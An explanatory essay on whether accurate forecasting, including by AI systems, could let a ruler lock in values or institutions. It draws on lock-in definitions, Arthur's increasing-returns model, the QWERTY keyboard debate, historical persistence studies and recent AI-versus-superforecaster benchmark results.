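# Could accurate prediction of society be used to lock in values or institutions?

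## The claim and the terms it depends on

Writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" for an event after which some important feature of society, such as who governs or which values the powerful hold, has far fewer likely outcomes than before. Much of this writing is about how advanced AI could let people fix values or institutions for thousands or even millions of years. These writers discuss accurate prediction of society as one of several ways to do this.

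The claim is that a ruler who could forecast social and economic change accurately enough could make the arrangement they favoured last for a very long time. The reasoning is that rulers and regimes have often lost power because something surprised them, such as an invention, an epidemic, a revolt or the effects of their own policy, and that a ruler with accurate forecasts would see such things coming and head them off. The philosopher William MacAskill gives a version of this argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He writes that AI systems would process far more information than people can, model complex systems more precisely and forecast further ahead, so people would be much less likely to lose their influence through a mistake.

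MacAskill is answering a common objection, that the effects of anything people do now, short of causing extinction, will fade over a long enough time. He spends only a few sentences of his answer on prediction. He also discusses immortal rulers, constitutions enforced by AI systems, a worldwide concentration of power, and "technological maturity", the hypothetical point at which all major technologies exist and no new one can disrupt anyone's plans.

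It is hard to say how much past instability came from surprise. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky argues that emperors and dictators who wanted to keep things as they were failed because they aged and died, new generations replaced old ones, governments could watch and control only a little of what went on, natural events disrupted them, and rival societies attacked. Better forecasts would help against natural disruption and some of the disorder. They would not stop rulers from ageing and dying, and a ruler may foresee an invasion and still lose the war. But ageing may matter less than it seems. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, which implies that most dictators lose power for other reasons.

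### What counts as lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues also give the definition of lock-in that MacAskill calls the best he knows. A feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a particular time if its outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer possibilities keeping more than a trivial probability. Human extinction meets this definition, as does global value lock-in, the case that worries them most. Powerful actors might adopt any of many different values before a global value lock-in, but afterwards they all hold values from a much narrower set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. They reserve the phrase for episodes that last at least millions of years, so nothing in recorded history could qualify, but historical cases can test the steps by which a lock-in might come about over years or centuries.

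The definition allows society to keep changing after lock-in. In MacAskill's example, either the United States or China becomes the dominant world power. The winner's government might change a great deal over the following centuries, but which country won would still have determined much about the long run.

If lock-in is defined in terms of uncertainty, the definition depends on whose uncertainty is meant. It can't be the forecaster's own, because then learning more about the future would be enough to lock it in. An astronomer who works out the date of an eclipse does not cause the eclipse. Finnveden and colleagues instead use an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like this one, and who still treats effectively unpredictable things, such as the weather, as random. Lock-in happens when that observer's range of likely outcomes shrinks. By that measure, a government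 that buys a better forecasting system has changed nothing until it acts on what it learns.

Other writers define lock-in by what people are able to do. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term to mean that key aspects of a civilisation's future have become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues object that this definition requires saying who has which options, which is often unclear. For example, if engineers build an AI system to dislike a certain change, it is hard to say whether the system is able to make that change.

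MacAskill objects for a different reason. Some of the cases he most wants the word to cover involve rulers who could change their minds, and society with them, but never do. For example, a ruling family might be able to call a free election in any year but never call one. It is doubtful whether this counts as lock-in under Ord's wording, but it does under the probability definition once a free election has become very unlikely. The difference matters for prediction because a ruler who governs by forecast continually adjusts policy and keeps the power to change its direction. If lock-in required that nobody could change course, this sort of control would hardly ever count.

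MacAskill therefore prefers the phrase "persistent path-dependence". An outcome is path-dependent if different earlier events would have led to a different outcome. A familiar source of path dependence is increasing returns, in which each adoption of an option makes the next adoption more attractive. MacAskill calls path dependence persistent when the effect lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime. Some writers distinguish path dependence from lock-in. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), for example, uses "path dependence" only for the way history channels a trajectory, and "lock-in" for the way a choice becomes hard to reverse. MacAskill sees no sharp boundary between them, because nobody can say exactly how far uncertainty has to fall before the change counts as lock-in.

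The probability definition also has drawbacks. Its proponents admit that it puts a leader's rash decision to freeze a first guess in the same class as the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries and remains open to argument. It also covers outcomes nobody intended. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson complains that talk of value lock-in mixes two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids deviation. In the other, decentralised competition continues until the fittest values become the most common. Both would narrow the range of likely values, but only the takeover involves anyone who could use a forecast.

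### Forecasts, conditional forecasts and control

Suppose a government foresees a recession next year. The finance ministry can use that forecast to set money aside for unemployment benefit. To prevent the recession, it needs a conditional forecast, meaning a forecast of what will happen if it takes a particular action, such as how much more firms would produce if it cut taxes by a given amount. Even with a good conditional forecast, the ministry may be unable to act, because parliament will not pass the tax cut or lenders will not finance it. Foreseeing an outcome, knowing what would change it and having the means to change it are separate abilities that are easily confused in arguments about prediction and power.

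Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and colleagues drew the line between the first two in *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015). A person who sees clouds and wonders whether to carry an umbrella needs only the chance of rain. An official who considers paying for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. Write X for the action, Y for the outcome and π for the decision-maker's payoff, which depends on both. The gain from doing slightly more of X is then

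dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X)

The first term on the right is the direct value of the action. Its size depends on Y (an umbrella is worth more in the rain), so the decision-maker needs a forecast of Y. The last factor, ∂Y/∂X, is the effect of the action on the outcome, and estimating it requires knowledge of causes. This effect is zero for the umbrella, but the rain dance has no direct value, so its whole value depends on this effect. Machine learning methods are good at forecasting Y, but as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, a model tuned for forecasting gives little assurance about the separate influence of each input without many further assumptions. The formula also applies only if the decision-maker is free to choose X, which is the third ability.

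Whether a ruler's problem resembles the umbrella or the rain dance depends on which outcome is being considered. A king who foresees a bad harvest and fills the granaries doesn't change the weather, but he does change the chance of a bread riot. For lock-in, the outcome is whether the arrangement survives, and any measure that protects the arrangement affects that outcome. So the controller (the person, group or institution that holds the forecasts and acts on them) eventually needs conditional forecasts. MacAskill's argument also depends on them, because avoiding a mistake means comparing what would follow from each available choice.

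Acting on a forecast also changes the conditions the forecaster learned from. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), a working paper from a workshop of computer scientists, statisticians, lawyers and social scientists, designers of automated decision systems usually treat their task as pure prediction, in which a system learns patterns from a sample of a population and applies them to other members of it. Once an agency uses such a system, the system amounts to a policy intervention, and its accuracy on the sample is no longer enough to judge it by.

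Control can also make predictions more accurate. In Next Big Idea Club's *The Future Is Too Important to Leave to the Algorithms*, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz gives the extreme case of a jailer, who can easily predict where a prisoner will be the next day. A regime may likewise forecast well because it leaves people few choices, in which case its accuracy is a result of its power and not a cause of it.

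### Five conditions

For prediction to produce lock-in, five things have to be true together.

1. The outcomes on which the arrangement's survival depends are predictable, early enough to leave time for action.
2. The controller predicts them better than its opponents do.
3. The controller has a lever that works, which means that it knows what an action would do and is able to take it.
4. People's responses to the forecast, or to the action based on it, do not undo the forecast.
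5. The controller can renew its advantage for as long as the lock-in is to last.

If one of them fails, lock-in may still happen, but something other than prediction will have brought it about.

Véliz rejects the first condition. In a 2026 conversation with Caroline Green about her book *Prophecy*, Véliz argues that all data are about the past and that no data exist for the events that most influence history. She adds that experts are no better than anyone else at predicting where their field is going. MacAskill in effect replies that new technologies, one large class of such events, will eventually run out. Until then, the condition may hold for some outcomes and not others. For example, a party that can forecast next year's vote closely may have no idea which invention will transform the economy in twenty years.

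The second condition concerns relative accuracy, because predictive power is the ability to forecast social and economic outcomes better than simple rules or rivals do. A forecast that everyone shares gives no one much predictive power. If a government used one to anticipate a revolt, the rebels could use it to anticipate the crackdown.

The fourth condition exists because people and institutions read forecasts and react to them. A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it is about because someone acts on it. Some predictions come true for this reason. Véliz gives the example of hiring software that marks an applicant as unemployable. Other companies use much the same software and data, so they reject the applicant too, and the software appears to have been right. Predictions that come true this way cause a controller little trouble, but predictions can also fail because people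 learn what the controller expects them to do and do something else.

MacAskill calls his mechanism for the fifth condition lock-in escape velocity. A world government secures itself for ten years, uses those years to secure another twenty, uses those to secure forty, and so on. Suppose the government has a 90 percent chance of surviving each term. If every term lasts ten years, its chance of lasting a thousand years is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. If the terms double in length, seventeen of them cover 1.3 million years, and its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 6. The hazard rate, which is the chance that the government ends in a given year if it has lasted until then, stays near 1 percent when terms are constant but roughly halves from each term to the next when they double. A controller that only maintains its forecasting lead faces the constant rate. To lower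 that rate, it has to use each period of safety to make the next one safer.

Finnveden and colleagues describe a similar gradual process. They note that it makes a lock-in easier to begin, because nobody has to make all the sacrifices stability requires, or decide exactly what to preserve, at the start. There may also be no identifiable moment at which the lock-in happened.

### Good lock-in, bad lock-in and early warning

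None of these definitions makes lock-in inherently bad. Ord counts as an existential catastrophe a world in which civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form, with little or no value. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that people might also want to make some things permanent, such as basic human rights, and that some stability may be necessary to prevent bad values from becoming permanent. They suggest an institution that could be changed only in a few approved ways, such as through democratic voting or moral reflection. In *What is lock-in?*, Formation Research, a group that studies the risks of lock-in, proposes a permanent rule against banning criticism, arguing that it would keep every other arrangement open to challenge.

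Prediction can help people avoid a lock-in as well as bring one about. Ord argues that we need foresight for risks that allow no second chance, since trial and error is useless against them. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), another Forethought paper, lists ways to delay a lock-in or improve it: clauses that make major treaties lapse unless governments renew them, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and international limits on AI development that would give people more time to deliberate. No one will agree to such measures until somebody predicts the lock-in.

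People who warn of a coming lock-in need a lever as much as any ruler does, but they differ from a ruler on the fourth condition. A ruler wants the forecast to stay true after people react to it, whereas those giving the warning want the reaction to be strong enough to make it false. Véliz, who calls most public predictions "power plays in disguise", advises her readers to treat every prediction as an invitation to defy it.

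## Competing technologies: how early events can fix an outcome

A controller may be able to make an arrangement last for centuries without forecasting that far ahead. Economists who study competing technologies have described how, under increasing returns, a small early advantage can decide which option prevails. Its users then keep it in place without anyone having to plan for it.

The best-known account of this process is W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), opens with an island where cars have just arrived. Drivers may use either side of the road and prefer neither. Once enough drivers happen to favour one side, the rest join them for their own safety. A dog running into the road at the right moment might have decided which side won, and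 nobody could have predicted the outcome from the drivers' preferences.

### Arthur's model

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. People choose between them one at a time, as their old machines wear out. Each person takes whichever technology offers the higher payoff at that moment and keeps it permanently. Half of them, whom Arthur calls type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. The payoff also depends on n_A and n_B, the numbers of people who have already adopted each.

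| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
| Type S | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

The natural preferences mean that a_R is larger than b_R and b_S is larger than a_S. Each earlier adoption adds r or s to the payoff. These values are positive when engineers learn from use and improve the design, as they did with supersonic aircraft. They are negative when growth drives up costs, as with hydroelectric power, where good dam sites run out.

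With positive r and s, every R at first picks A and every S picks B. A's lead over B therefore moves up or down by one with each arrival, like a gambler's winnings on a series of coin tosses. This continues until one lead becomes too large. An S gives up on B once A's lead exceeds (b_S − a_S)/s, and an R gives up on A once B's lead exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r. Past either threshold both types choose the leader, so its lead can only grow. A random walk between two such thresholds will reach one of them sooner or later, and the chance that A wins is

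s(a_R − b_R) / [s(a_R − b_R) + r(b_S − a_S)]

Suppose type R adopters value technology A at 19.5 points and B at 10, type S adopters value them the other way round, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds one point to its value. A technology wins once it leads by ten adopters. Each has an even chance of winning, and on average 100 people will have chosen before one does. Five extra adopters for A at the start would raise its chance to 75 percent. Once A leads by sixty, five extra adopters for B make no difference, and a government would have to pay the next type S adopter more than 50 points to choose B.

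An observer who knows all the payoffs but not the order in which people arrive can predict that one technology will take over the market and give the odds for each, but can't say which it will be. If r and s are negative, people switch to whichever technology has fallen behind, so the market settles near an even split and the order of arrival no longer matters.

This led Arthur to speculate that it might be impossible, even in principle, to predict an economy accurately and with certainty, for much the same reason that long-range weather forecasting is difficult. Even if economists knew in advance about every war, earthquake and cartel, and every technology soon to come, their models would still be finite. Some events would be too small for the models to include, and increasing returns could amplify those events until they decided the outcome.

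The model leaves out ownership of A or B, price cuts to win customers, and the option of waiting to see what others do. Arthur notes that if the benefits of further adoption level off, the two technologies may end up sharing the market.

### The keyboard and its critics

The standard historical example comes from Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal bars carrying the letters tended to jam when struck in quick succession, so Sholes spent years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to keep them apart. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and completed the layout now known as QWERTY. Sales were poor at first, and David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s.

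Rival machines soon removed the reason for the layout. Some had no type bars, and two successful makes offered an "Ideal" keyboard whose main row held ten letters that could spell over 70 percent of English words. But touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s, had developed on Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and learners wanted to train on the machines that offices had. Changing a keyboard cost manufacturers less than retraining cost typists, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without type bars began to offer QWERTY as well.

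David argued that the industry had standardised too early on the wrong system. As evidence he cited the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. In US Navy experiments during the 1940s, retraining typists on Dvorak's layout had supposedly paid for itself within ten days.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and again in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). They found a copy of the Navy report held by an organisation that promotes the Dvorak keyboard. Fourteen typists had gone from 32 words a minute to 56 after 83 hours on the Dvorak keyboard, a gain of 75 percent, while eighteen who retrained on QWERTY had gained 28 percent. But the experimenters had compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, while for the QWERTY group they had compared the average of the first four tests with the average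 of the last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. According to a later investigator, Earle Strong, Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

Strong's own test, for the US government's General Services Administration in the 1950s, favoured QWERTY. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new keyboard. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who practised on QWERTY. The test was small, and it bears more directly on whether an office should retrain its staff than on which layout a beginner in 1890 should have learned.

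The origin of the layout now looks less accidental too. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that Sholes and his partner James Densmore designed it well for the machine they had. Some letters had to sit next to each other in the ring of metal bars, so the two men chose pairs that English rarely uses. Typing a 145,000-word Mark Twain book would have made neighbouring bars strike in succession 146 times with QWERTY, against 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. That fits Arthur's remark that most real cases begin with a sensible choice, which people can't easily abandon when conditions change.

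A choice doesn't have to be bad to be locked in, although much of this debate is about whether markets choose badly. Lock-in requires only that something else could have happened. If QWERTY won because it was better, different early events would probably have led to the same keyboard. But *The Fable of the Keys* concludes only that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. If so, quality doesn't explain why it won, but early events might. The layout has lasted for about 150 years, even though anyone can now switch a computer to another one for free, though they then have to learn it.

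### Foresight as a defence

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis divide path dependence into three degrees. In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out to be a mistake, but nobody could have known this at the time. In the third, people knew or could have known of a better path and had a workable way to take it, but did not.

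They doubt that markets often make such avoidable mistakes, because anyone who can foresee one has a reason to prevent it. The owner of a better technology can sell it at a loss to early users and recover the money from later ones. The owner of a worse technology can try this too, but has smaller future gains to cover the losses. Adopters in Arthur's model get stuck with the worse technology partly because the model includes no such owners.

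Sony's Betamax format for home video recorders, for example, launched in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. Its rival VHS used a larger cassette, which allowed longer recordings. RCA, the American company that sold VHS machines from 1977, had asked for enough tape to record a football game. By mid-1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one in the United States, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Both sides had cut prices and recruited partners, so Liebowitz and Margolis attribute the result to recording time. In terms of Arthur's model, Sony's lead never reached the threshold because so many buyers preferred VHS.

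Laboratory evidence gives this optimism limited support. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran sixty contests between two platforms, and their subjects never got stuck on the worse one, even when it had a substantial head start, according to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). Heggedal and Helland (2012) reproduced the result. But when they raised some of the payoffs for failing to settle on a common platform, which should not have changed which platform was the better bet, the result disappeared. Whether people escape a bad standard seems to depend on details that a theorist might consider unimportant.

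If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, better prediction should make harmful lock-in rarer, at least in markets. But their argument assumes that the people who would benefit from the better path can pay for it, or that somebody can profit by acting for them. They mention that one reason economists give for such failures is that some of the people affected are not yet born. When a ruler chooses a constitution, for example, the citizens of the next century cannot offer to pay for a different one.

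### What a controller would need to know

To exploit increasing returns, a controller must know that they exist, when intervening will still affect the outcome, and which option to support. The controller doesn't need to predict each later adoption.

An urn of coloured balls, a device named after the mathematician George Pólya, shows how much the timing can matter. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. If the urn holds R red balls and B blue ones, the expected red share after the next draw is

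[R/(R+B)] × [(R+1)/(R+B+1)] + [B/(R+B)] × [R/(R+B+1)] = R/(R+B)

A colour's expected final share therefore always equals its present share. Adding eight red balls before the first draw makes nine out of ten balls red and raises red's expected final share from 50 to 90 percent. If the person instead waits until 1,000 draws have come out evenly, there are 501 balls of each colour. Adding eight red balls then brings red to 509 out of 1,010 and raises its expected final share by only about 0.4 percentage points. The late addition still helps if all that matters is which colour ends up with the majority, because it raises red's chance of that from 50 to about 60 percent. The early addition would have raised that chance to 99.8 percent.

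This simple urn can settle at any mixture, and if it starts with one ball of each colour, every final share of red is equally likely. Arthur's model ends with one technology dominant because a large enough lead wins over even the people who prefer the other. One colour's share also approaches 100 percent in a more general urn that David describes, where the returns to being ahead grow without limit. In the simple urn, a push has less effect with every draw. In Arthur's model, "early" means before either technology has a decisive lead, and a push can work until then, however many adoptions there have been.

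In practice it is hard to recognise the moment while it lasts. Densmore wrote in 1872 that it was better to have all keyboards alike, but letters that Galbraith and Kay examined show that in 1877 the partners were still considering changes to the rows and keys, which would have altered the layout. Governments have the same difficulty. Arthur advised a government that clearly prefers one technology to support it from the outset, because a small subsidy for a losing technology later achieves nothing, and a large one may drive out the current winner. But he added that the eventual returns to a technology can be hard to judge. This uncertainty can also be a reason to delay a choice that will be hard to reverse.

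Choosing which option to push may require the longest forecast, because a controller has to know that the option will still serve the controller's purposes after it has won. Remington's keyboard layout became the standard, but rival manufacturers could copy it cheaply, so lock-in protected the layout but not the company. A ruler might likewise secure a constitution that later serves the ruler's opponents.

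Rivals may see the same opportunity, as the makers of VHS did, and cancel out each other's efforts. David also notes that a system may win merely because buyers expect it to, which means a forecast can itself affect which system wins. A controller who gets past these obstacles no longer needs to forecast continually, because users want to stay compatible with one another. This advantage lasts only until the technology is replaced. Liebowitz and Margolis point out in Reason that personal computers displaced mainframes and Windows displaced DOS, despite people's large investments in the older systems.

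### From markets to politics

Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for claims of inferior lock-in in private markets, but acknowledged that less is known about other settings. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that increasing returns should be common in politics and that the forces that correct mistakes are weaker there than in markets.

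This is partly because political action usually benefits a person only if others join in. A voter who backs a new party gains little unless many others do, so established parties keep an advantage, much as established keyboard layouts do. People also make long-term plans around laws and agencies, as workers do around a public pension. Politics also involves power, which Arthur's model leaves out. A group that wins an early contest can use its authority to rewrite the rules and weaken its opponents before the next one. Voters find it hard to trace a bad result to its cause, politicians seldom look far beyond the next election, and constitutions are deliberately hard to amend.

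Political scientists call the periods in which such paths begin critical junctures. Giovanni Capoccia and R. Daniel Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), define them as fairly short periods in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome being studied. For a controller, they correspond to the first draws from the urn. Historians identify critical junctures in hindsight, but a controller would have to recognise one at the time and know which choice would have the desired effect.

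Kathleen Thelen, another political scientist, objects that accounts modelled on QWERTY make politics look too open at the beginning and too closed afterwards. Those already in power constrain the initial choice, and the losers can keep organising after it has been made and may gradually turn an institution to a different use. *Why do we need social singularity?* raises a related objection to two scenarios in which AI gradually takes influence away from people. Both include feedback that reinforces the trend but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as public opposition.

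### Traces of distant events

Economists have looked for long-lasting effects of early events by comparing places with different histories. In *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013), Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested the economist Ester Boserup's idea that plough farming shaped beliefs about women's proper place. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing, so men did more of the field work in societies that used the plough, and the beliefs that arose from this division of labour may have outlived it. They matched records of traditional farming to the ancestors of present-day populations. After adjustment for other differences, women's participation in the labour force was more than ten percentage points lower where those ancestors had used the plough.

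Societies that already favoured men might have been more willing to adopt the plough, which would produce the same pattern. To account for this possibility, Alesina and colleagues compared societies whose land suited crops that benefit from ploughing, such as wheat and barley, with those whose land suited crops that benefit less, such as millet and sorghum. They also found the pattern among children of immigrants who grew up in the same country but had different ancestry.

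Between 1573 and 1812, the Spanish colonial government forced villages within a fixed area to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), Melissa Dell compared districts on either side of that area's boundary. About two centuries after the forced labour ended, households inside the boundary consumed around 25 percent less than those outside, and the share of children with stunted growth was about six percentage points higher.

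These effects are large but fall far short of lock-in. They are differences between averages, and women's employment rose steeply during the twentieth century in many countries with a history of ploughing. Nobody used forecasting to produce these effects, either. The colonial government in Peru wanted silver and was not trying to influence household incomes in the twenty-first century.

*The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Morgan Kelly, 2019) questions whether many such effects are real. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other in things like climate, wealth and religion, so a hundred neighbouring districts provide far less independent evidence than a hundred unrelated ones. Standard methods that ignore this can make a coincidence look highly significant. Kelly replaced the historical variables in 27 published studies with artificial ones that were random except that nearby places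 had similar values. The artificial variables commonly fitted the modern data better than the real historical variables did. When Kelly instead replaced the modern outcomes with random patterns, the historical variables often appeared to explain those too.

Comparing places on either side of a boundary, as Dell does, removes many of the differences between distant regions, although neighbouring villages can still share soils and roads. The immigrant evidence provides a check on the plough study that doesn't depend on where people live now, but the home countries of the immigrants' parents are also clustered geographically. Kelly's results mean that published estimates are a poor guide to how much a ruler's early intervention could achieve centuries later, but the results don't prove that history has no lasting effects.

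## AI forecasters and simulated populations: how well societies can be predicted

Spain's colonial government in Peru shaped the country two centuries ahead without meaning to. A government that set out to do the same would need far longer forecasts than any that researchers have scored. Most of the evidence on social prediction comes from tournaments in which people and AI systems estimate how likely events are to happen within a few months. The most accurate forecasters in tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run became known as superforecasters, and AI systems are now usually compared with them.

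An AI forecaster is typically a language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with software that makes it search for news, check how often similar things have happened and merge several estimates into one probability. Its main advantage is the amount of work it can do. A human forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the company's system read Amharic election results from Ethiopia for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. In half an hour, a language model can do research that would take this forecaster a week.

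### How tournaments score a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives a coup an 80 percent chance. If the coup happens, the squared gap between forecast and outcome is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't, the squared gap is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The forecaster's Brier score is the average of these squared gaps over all questions, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

Write q for the forecast and p for the chance that a forecaster with all the available knowledge would give. The expected score is then

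(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the forecaster's error, which better research can reduce, and the second is the uncertainty in the events themselves, which no forecaster can remove. Even a perfect forecaster of events with a true chance of 80 percent would average 0.16. A low score may therefore mean only that the questions were easy, so organisers compare forecasters on the same questions or adjust for difficulty.

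### AI systems and the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half its questions come from databases on subjects such as armed conflicts and share prices, and half from prediction markets and similar sites, where people bet on events or estimate their chances. Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made, so a model can't have memorised them.

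*ForecastBench* (2024) reported that expert forecasters beat the best model in the benchmark's first results. A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). If models kept improving at the same linear rate, they would match superforecasters around November 2026.

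AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters a few months earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

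The human forecasts in this comparison are a weak baseline, though. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, points out that the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and worked largely alone, whereas they normally discuss and update forecasts in teams. The Institute warns that its comparison grows less reliable as the human forecasts age, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026.

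What the market questions measure is also unclear, because each one comes with a recent market price that a forecaster could copy. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested 527 sets of forecasts against that price. 442 sets did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench scores entries on an index where 50 is an uninformed guess and 100 is perfect. Its own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but copying the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

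AI forecasts may still contain information that market prices don't. The system described in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) was less accurate than the market consensus, but combining the two produced more accurate forecasts than the consensus alone.

The forecasting site Metaculus has more recent human data from regular contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. When an event happens, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability to the professionals', so zero is a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the averages below. The last column converts each average into the probability the bots would have given to an event that happened after the professionals put it at 50 percent.

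| Season | Bots' average score | Equivalent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. In mid-2026 Metaculus still considered the professionals clearly ahead, and its trend line pointed to parity around June 2027. That projection was for language models given a simple standard prompt, though, and the best bots use much more elaborate software. Four of the ten professionals in the summer contest outscored every bot. But in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants, AI systems took first, second and fifth places in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of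 the best human forecasters*.

FutureSearch, whose system came fifth, says that AI forecasting is already superhuman. In an interview published by The Transcript Desk as *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, cited ForecastBench, the Metaculus contests and profitable bets on prediction markets as evidence. He conceded that none of the three was very credible on its own.

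The company also tests AI systems by "pastcasting", in which they forecast events that have already happened, using only web pages saved before those events. On 2,386 such questions, FutureSearch reports a score of 0.116 for its best system and 0.120 for the best single model, Claude Opus 5. The leaderboard includes no human forecasters, so it can't show whether AI systems outperform people. On ForecastBench, the company's best entry ranked 19th out of 506 in November. It seems that the best AI systems and the best people are about equally good at forecasting questions that resolve within months, and that nobody has yet shown a clear AI lead.

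Cheaper forecasts may matter more to a controller than more accurate ones. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes paying $8 and waiting five minutes for an AI estimate of the chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. A team of human superforecasters would have cost thousands of dollars and taken weeks. At the AI's price, a government could get forecasts about every town, bill and rival politician.

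A government and its opponents could both buy AI forecasts, because the companies that make them sell to private and public customers. Hedge funds are the quickest to buy, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, and the British government has used a company called Mantic. A founder of Preseen told the newspaper he was a little scared that Russia or China might have better systems. To predict better than its rivals, a government would need data or models that they could not buy.

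### How much better forecasts could become

How much AI can outperform human forecasters depends on how much of their remaining error comes from ignorance and how much from chance, which is the p(1 − p) term in the formula above. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, think people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

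Daniel Reeves makes a similar case from a 2010 study he co-authored. In that study, prediction markets' forecasts of sports results and box-office takings had typical errors only 3 to 6 percent smaller than those of simple statistical models. If people with money at stake can hardly improve on a formula that uses home advantage and each team's past results, there may be little left to find out.

Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that the improvement is bigger than it sounds. Adding the teams' records to a model based only on which team was at home reduced the error by 0.8 percentage points, and the market reduced it by another 0.4, so the market's additional information helped half as much as knowing how good the two teams were.

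Alexander also argued that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. On Metaculus, where most questions are about geopolitics, professionals beat blind guessing by 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 for the markets in the sports study. Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated the point about even matches. When they looked only at games between a winning team and a losing one, the markets still had only a small advantage over the model that used past results. Alexander was not convinced, because geopolitical forecasters have removed much more uncertainty than the sports figures suggest is possible.

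To estimate the ceiling, Alexander used a scale on which the average person scores about 0, professional superforecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. He made three guesses about the best possible AI:

- It would score 56 if it improved on the best people by as much as the markets in Reeves's study improved on simple models.
- It would score 65 if the improvement matched the lead that Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, claims over ordinary superforecasters.
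- It would score 85 if top human forecasters fall as far short of perfection as top human chess players do.

He then imagined a prediction market at 50 percent on an event that later happens. The three AIs' forecasts for that event would average 54, 56 and 62 percent. He calls the conversions napkin maths, but still thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that AI will end up far better than the best humans.

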